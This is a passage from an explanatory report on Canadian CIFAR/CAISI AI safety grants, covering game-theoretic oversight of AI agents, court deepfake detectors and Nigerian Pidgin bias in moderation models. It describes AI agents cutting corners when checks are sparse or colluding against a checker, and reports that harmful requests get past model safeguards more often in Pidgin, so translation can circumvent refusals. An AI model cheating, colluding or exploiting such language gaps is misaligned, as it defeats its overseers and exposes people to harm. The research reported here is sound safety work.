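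- On 50 real insurance calls, even the best version approved about a fifth of the violations, mostly with high confidence.

The insurance result matters most because it came from real conversations. Pitis and colleagues concluded that the model is not yet reliable enough to enforce rules by itself and is better suited to flagging cases for review. They used language models to turn regulations into questions, a step towards the tool for training manuals, but left a general, tested method for future work.

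The researchers released the model, its training data of about 394,000 examples and their evaluation code. This is the most tangible result of the five grants, though CAISI funded only part of it. The same three funders also supported this paper, which does not list what each one paid for.

### Jin's two projects

Zhijing Jin, a University of Toronto professor and Vector faculty member, received a grant in February 2026 through the Alignment Project, a British-led international fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million and reports more than 800 applications for the 60 places. CIFAR supports four Canadian projects in the fund. Each receives $165,000 for one year, plus computing power, and CIFAR may extend the grant for a second year. CIFAR committed $1 million in total, enough to extend two of the four grants.

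Jin's project concerns systems in which several AI agents work together. Agents that each behave well when tested alone may still cause trouble in a group. Jin wants to use game theory, the mathematics of how decision-makers respond to each other, to prove that certain bad behaviour won't occur.

In a simple example of such a proof, one agent does a job and another checks a share *p* of its work. The first agent gains 10 points if it cuts a corner unnoticed and loses 40 if the second catches it. On average, cutting corners earns it 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* points. This is negative when *p* is above 20%, so if the second agent checks a quarter of the work, the first can expect to lose points by cheating.

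The guarantee holds only if the first agent cares about the points and calculates correctly, and the two agents don't collude. Real models don't always behave like the players in the theory. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that uses games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, reports that earlier research found older language models especially forgiving towards other players. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that these methods can oversimplify moral and cultural factors and can't replace human oversight. Jin's proofs would be most useful if the team also tested whether real agents meet these assumptions.

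The second grant came a month later, in a round of eight Catalyst Projects focused on the social sciences and humanities. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, gave only the total, which averages a little over $125,000 per project. Jin shares this project with Matt Ratto, also of the University of Toronto. They consider language models sociologically naive, because the models pick up correlations without understanding the society that produced them, and they want to correct this.

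Jin and Ratto plan to build components for causal and institutional reasoning into AI agents. For example, a model may treat a nurse as a woman because most nurses in its training text are women. Causal reasoning should help it distinguish this correlation from a causal link. Institutional reasoning concerns people's roles. A request for a patient's records may be proper from the treating doctor but improper from the patient's employer. The plan overlaps with work by Hadfield and co-authors, who test whether agents can learn a norm from scratch, whereas Jin and Ratto want to give agents knowledge of society to reason with.

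Neither project seems to have produced a paper, code or dataset that credits CAISI, but both grants are less than a year old. Jin was already working on both subjects. A newsletter from Jin's group, the Jinesis AI Lab, lists a conference paper on how AI agents interact under game-theoretic pressure, and Jin's prize-winning doctoral thesis was about causality in language processing. The group had raised $8 million since 2025 from CAISI and many other funders, and the Alignment Project grant is about 2% of that.

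### The tally by institute

CIFAR prints each researcher's affiliations in its announcements. Counting a project for every national institute named there gives these totals for the short grants:

| Round | Projects | Vector | Mila | Amii | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Projects, June 2025 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
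| Total | 22 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last four totals add up to 23 rather than 22 because Mila and Amii share one project. Vector-affiliated researchers also take part in both Solution Networks, the larger two-year projects on court evidence and dialect bias, so they are involved in seven of the 24 projects overall.

Vector has slightly fewer short-grant projects than Mila and Amii, but a difference of one project means little. Its count fell from three in the first Catalyst round to one in the second. Mila's and Amii's counts fell too, because CIFAR had turned to sociologists, economists and other researchers who mostly work outside the AI institutes, so Vector's drop isn't a sign of declining interest.

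Amii (2026) reported that two of the Alignment Project grants went to CIFAR chairs at Vector, but CIFAR lists only Jin there. It lists the other Toronto recipient, Yonatan Kahn, at the University of Toronto, with no chair. CIFAR is more likely to be right because it awarded the money, but if Amii is right, Vector's count rises to eight.

None of these was a grant to Vector as an organisation. U of T News' *U of T researchers named new CIFAR chairs in artificial intelligence* describes the chair holders, including Aspuru-Guzik, as University of Toronto researchers "associated with" Vector. Universities normally administer these professors' research money. The professors also choose their own topics and raise funds elsewhere. For instance, Aspuru-Guzik and McIlraith both won fellowships from Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy (University of Toronto, 2025).

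Vector still contributes to McIlraith's project. McIlraith and all four co-authors of the November paper list it as an affiliation and thank its sponsors for resources. Vector's part in Hadfield's project is less clear from the affiliations. CIFAR lists Vector as Hadfield's first affiliation, but on both debate papers Hadfield lists only Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and Harsh Satija is the only author who lists Vector.

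## Two-year projects on court evidence and dialect bias

In November 2025, CIFAR announced two Solution Networks, which have two years to build something people can use. One aims to help courts recognise AI-generated evidence, and the other to stop AI systems from treating Nigerian Pidgin as offensive.

*CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) lists two Vector-affiliated members on each team. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, and Vered Shwartz of the University of British Columbia are on the courts team, which Grossman co-directs with Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Wenhu Chen, who developed MMLU-Pro, are on the dialect team, which Seyyed-Kalantari co-directs with Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University. CIFAR's page for the dialect network,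 *Mitigating Dialect Bias*, gives Chen only a Waterloo affiliation.

### Why existing detectors serve courts badly

Forging a recording used to take money and skill, but now it often takes only a phone and a free program. The courts team expects to be most useful in ordinary cases, such as a custody dispute in which one parent submits a recording of the other screaming at the children. An expert could examine the recording, but the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive new CIFAR grants to address AI safety* (2025) calls this infeasible for all but the largest cases.

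The team also wants to catch invented content in court filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Some filings cite cases that don't exist, and others cite real cases that don't support the argument. According to CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, people without lawyers make these mistakes far more often than lawyers do. The tool's intended users include people without lawyers, who could use it to check a document before filing it.

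Grossman told The Canadian Press that commercial detectors are opaque and largely unreliable, often raise false alarms and are biased against non-native English speakers (*Real or fake?*, CFJC Today, 2025). "Largely unreliable" is too sweeping, at least for text. Jabarian and Imas found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that the best commercial detector made almost no errors, while open-source ones wrongly flagged up to 78% of human writing. That is a problem for the team, which has promised an open-source tool. Opacity is the better objection, because someone accused of forgery has to be able to challenge the accusation, and that is hard to do when a detector gives only a score and its method is secret.

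Judges can't rely on their eyes alone either. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public the kinds of photographs people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food. Half were real and half were AI-generated. The participants were right 64.8% of the time, but did no better than chance on fakes from the two strongest image generators. They also judged just over half of the real receipts to be fake.

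Four general-purpose AI models made the opposite mistake. They never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator. The models are now about a year old, so newer ones may do better, though the fakes would be better too.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when fakes are rare. Take a hypothetical court that receives 1,000 exhibits, 20 of them fake. Its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real exhibits:

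| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake exhibits | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real exhibits | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 exhibits that the detector flags are fake, or about 27%, so a judge who treated a flag as proof would usually be wrong. The detector is much more useful for clearing exhibits, since only two of the 933 it passes are fake.

The probability that a flagged exhibit is fake also depends on the other evidence in the case. This detector is 18 times as likely to flag a fake as a real exhibit (90% divided by 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of forgery by 18. The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49, and rise to 18 to 49. If other evidence had already put the probability of forgery at 50%, the same flag would raise it to about 95%.

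The assumed detector is probably better than real ones. OpenTrain's *SynCred-Bench* tests detectors on AI-generated images with realistic text and layouts. With false alarms held to 5%, commercial detectors caught 57.6% of the fakes and open-source ones caught fewer than 5%. At the commercial detectors' rate, only about 19% of the flags in the hypothetical court would be right.

This is why Grossman wants the tool to report its confidence and the reasons for it. Human experts give probabilities too, as Thomson Reuters points out. But a confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that when the tool reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Asking a chatbot how sure it is won't produce a calibrated figure. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, people were generally more accurate when they felt more confident, but all four AI models were less accurate when they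 reported more confidence.

### What the courts team has released

Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, reports that the team is first pairing real documents and images with closely matched fakes, and will then train models to tell them apart. The finished tool should explain why it flags an item by pointing to details such as odd shadows or a wrong time stamp. The team also plans contests in which outsiders try to make forgeries that the tool fails to detect.

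Its first public software, *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026. The free package combines 61 existing detectors for text, images and audio with 22 datasets for testing them. Researchers used to have to install each detector separately and often couldn't compare the results. DetectZoo makes the comparison much easier, but it contains no new detection method, and a court clerk would struggle to use it because it requires programming.

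The second release, *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence* by McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, matters more for courts. It contains 720 real and 785 manipulated images from surveillance cameras, dashcams and ordinary photographs. Some edits change the weather or lighting. Others alter one important detail, for example by removing a person or changing the colour of a traffic light. The remaining fakes are entirely AI-generated. The team made most of them with short requests to commercial image generators, because a typical litigant would do the same.

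Four publicly available detectors did badly on these images. The best one caught 47% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 22% of the real images. It did little better than chance on dashcam pictures and missed some fakes that the team had refined by hand in Photoshop. McConvey and colleagues consider a false alarm the more damaging error in court because it discredits genuine evidence.

About 70% of that detector's flags were right, but more than half of the images in the test were fake. In the hypothetical court with 20 fakes among 1,000 exhibits, it would flag about nine fakes and 220 real exhibits, so only 4% of its flags would be right. The team tested no commercial detectors and did not retrain any of the four on its own images, so a purpose-built tool may do considerably better.

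PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI research, also lists a June 2026 paper by the team on a similar collection for forged documents. The team seems to have published less on invented citations, though UBC's *AI in the law* (2026) reports that Shwartz is working on text hallucinations. Invented citations may be an easier problem in one respect, because software can look up whether a case exists, but checking whether the case supports the lawyer's argument is harder. In June 2026 other researchers released *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify legal citations.

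The image paper credits the CAISI program, so this grant has a clearer public result than most of the shorter ones. Vector's role is hard to see. Shwartz and one colleague list Vector as an affiliation on the DetectZoo paper, but Grossman lists only Waterloo, and nobody lists Vector on the image paper.

There is no sign yet of a working prototype or a test in a court. The grant runs until about November 2027, so the project isn't late. The team's advisory board includes judges and groups that support people without lawyers. Grossman expects a "minimum viable product" within the two years and is thinking about later funding, because the tool will need constant updating as image generators improve. A tool that catches crude fakes would still help family courts, but without later funding it could be out of date soon after release.

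### How harmless Pidgin can look toxic

More than 140 million people, mostly in West Africa, speak Nigerian Pidgin, according to CIFAR. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a federal body that funds research in developing countries, is co-funding the project. In Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025), Ogbuokiri gives the example of "I wan chop. Come chop," a friendly invitation to eat. A model trained mostly on standard English may associate "chop" with knives and axes and interpret the invitation as a threat.

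Unfamiliar words are part of the explanation, but moderation models also copy the mistakes of the people who labelled their training examples toxic or harmless. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study of African American English in which such models were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Labellers marked fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. A model trained on labels made without that information learns to treat the dialect's spelling and grammar as signs of abuse.

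Chatbots can learn a similar bias from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to teach it what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that these models often scored African American Language below equivalent text in mainstream English.

But most of this evidence comes from the United States, and Pidgin may differ. Brooks wrote that language models "often misinterpret" dialects like Pidgin as toxic. The network's directors, Mohanna, Ogbuokiri and Seyyed-Kalantari, were more careful in *Canadian Leadership for Inclusive AI Governance in the Global South* (2026), where they later wrote that the extent of AI bias against African English dialects "remains unknown". The mechanism is plausible, but the network still has to show how large the problem is.

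### Measuring the bias and reducing it

Researchers usually measure such a bias by writing each sentence in both Pidgin and standard English and comparing how the model treats the two versions. Suppose a moderation model flags 30 of 1,000 harmless sentences in standard English and 120 of the same sentences in Pidgin. The meaning is the same, so the language must account for the fourfold difference.

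The comparison works only if the pairs match, which local speakers can help check. The network plans to have a group of citizens in Nigeria evaluate its data and the models. They can reject a stilted translation, or notice that a phrase is a joke in one place and an insult in another. Several people should label each sentence, because labellers' own attitudes affect what they find toxic.

Spelling is another difficulty. *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin* (Lin, Scholman and colleagues, 2024) explains that Pidgin is traditionally a spoken language with no standard spelling. A benchmark with only one spelling of each word would therefore miss much of what people write. Pidgin also varies, and *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2024) found that AI models have learned a Pidgin that differs from the one Nigerians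 use.

The benchmark also needs harmful sentences, or a model that approved everything would get a perfect score. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models and found that harmful requests generally got past their safeguards more often in Pidgin than in English. Models may therefore be too lenient with harmful Pidgin as well as too strict with the harmless kind, and making them more tolerant overall would let more harmful requests through.

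One way to reduce the bias is to train the model further on the paired sentences. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) did this for African American English, using the model's score for the standard version as the target for both. If a model gave the standard version of Ogbuokiri's invitation a toxicity score of 0.05 and the Pidgin version 0.60, training would pull the second score towards the first. The method can't correct an error in the standard version's score, and it depends heavily on accurate translation.

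Companies can also change what they do with a score. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard English on average, but argued that the greater harm comes from the cut-off people choose for removing posts. A platform that knew its model was unreliable in Pidgin could send flagged Pidgin posts to a moderator who speaks it instead of deleting them.

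By December 2026 the dialect network seems to have released no dataset, research paper or software. Its directors have written editorials, and in *Inclusive AI*, Seyyed-Kalantari and Mohanna (2026) urge Canada to make dialect bias a pillar of its AI strategy. CIFAR had promised the "first ever" bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, but others have already done part of this work. The October 2026 safety study includes 400 Pidgin prompts, though its researchers have not released them. In *Wazobia Eval*, Okoye (2026) published more than 550 examples that test whether models understand emotion, sarcasm and culture in Pidgin. Neither measures how often moderation systems penalize harmless Pidgin, so the network can still make a useful contribution.

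### Present harms and advanced systems

Neither project addresses the risk of people losing control of a very capable AI system. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs had wanted CAISI to put such global risks first, and their objection applies strongly here because the networks received the largest individual grants in the program.

The program's remit includes both kinds of risk. CIFAR describes it as seeking solutions to "complex AI safety challenges" as well as practical tools for responsible AI, and CAISI's mandate covers both synthetic content and dangerous systems. CIFAR has acted on this by joining the Alignment Project. It has also funded researchers who take the gravest risks seriously, including Hadfield and McIlraith, who co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023).

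The remit is broad, but critics can still object to the priorities. CIFAR has committed $1.4 million to the two networks and $1 million to its part of the Alignment Project. The gap is narrower than these figures suggest because some Catalyst Projects, such as McIlraith's work on rules for AI agents, also bear on the control of advanced systems. Still, CIFAR has not explained publicly how it divides the money between the two kinds of risk, so critics can't tell whether the balance is deliberate or just reflects the applications it received.

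The case for the courts project is fairly strong because fake evidence can already send someone to prison, and a small team can plausibly build a tool that helps. The dialect project is harder to call urgent until its researchers measure the bias, but it may matter more for advanced AI than its critics would expect. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but accepts it in Pidgin, anyone who can translate the request can get around the safeguard, and the danger grows with the model's abilities.
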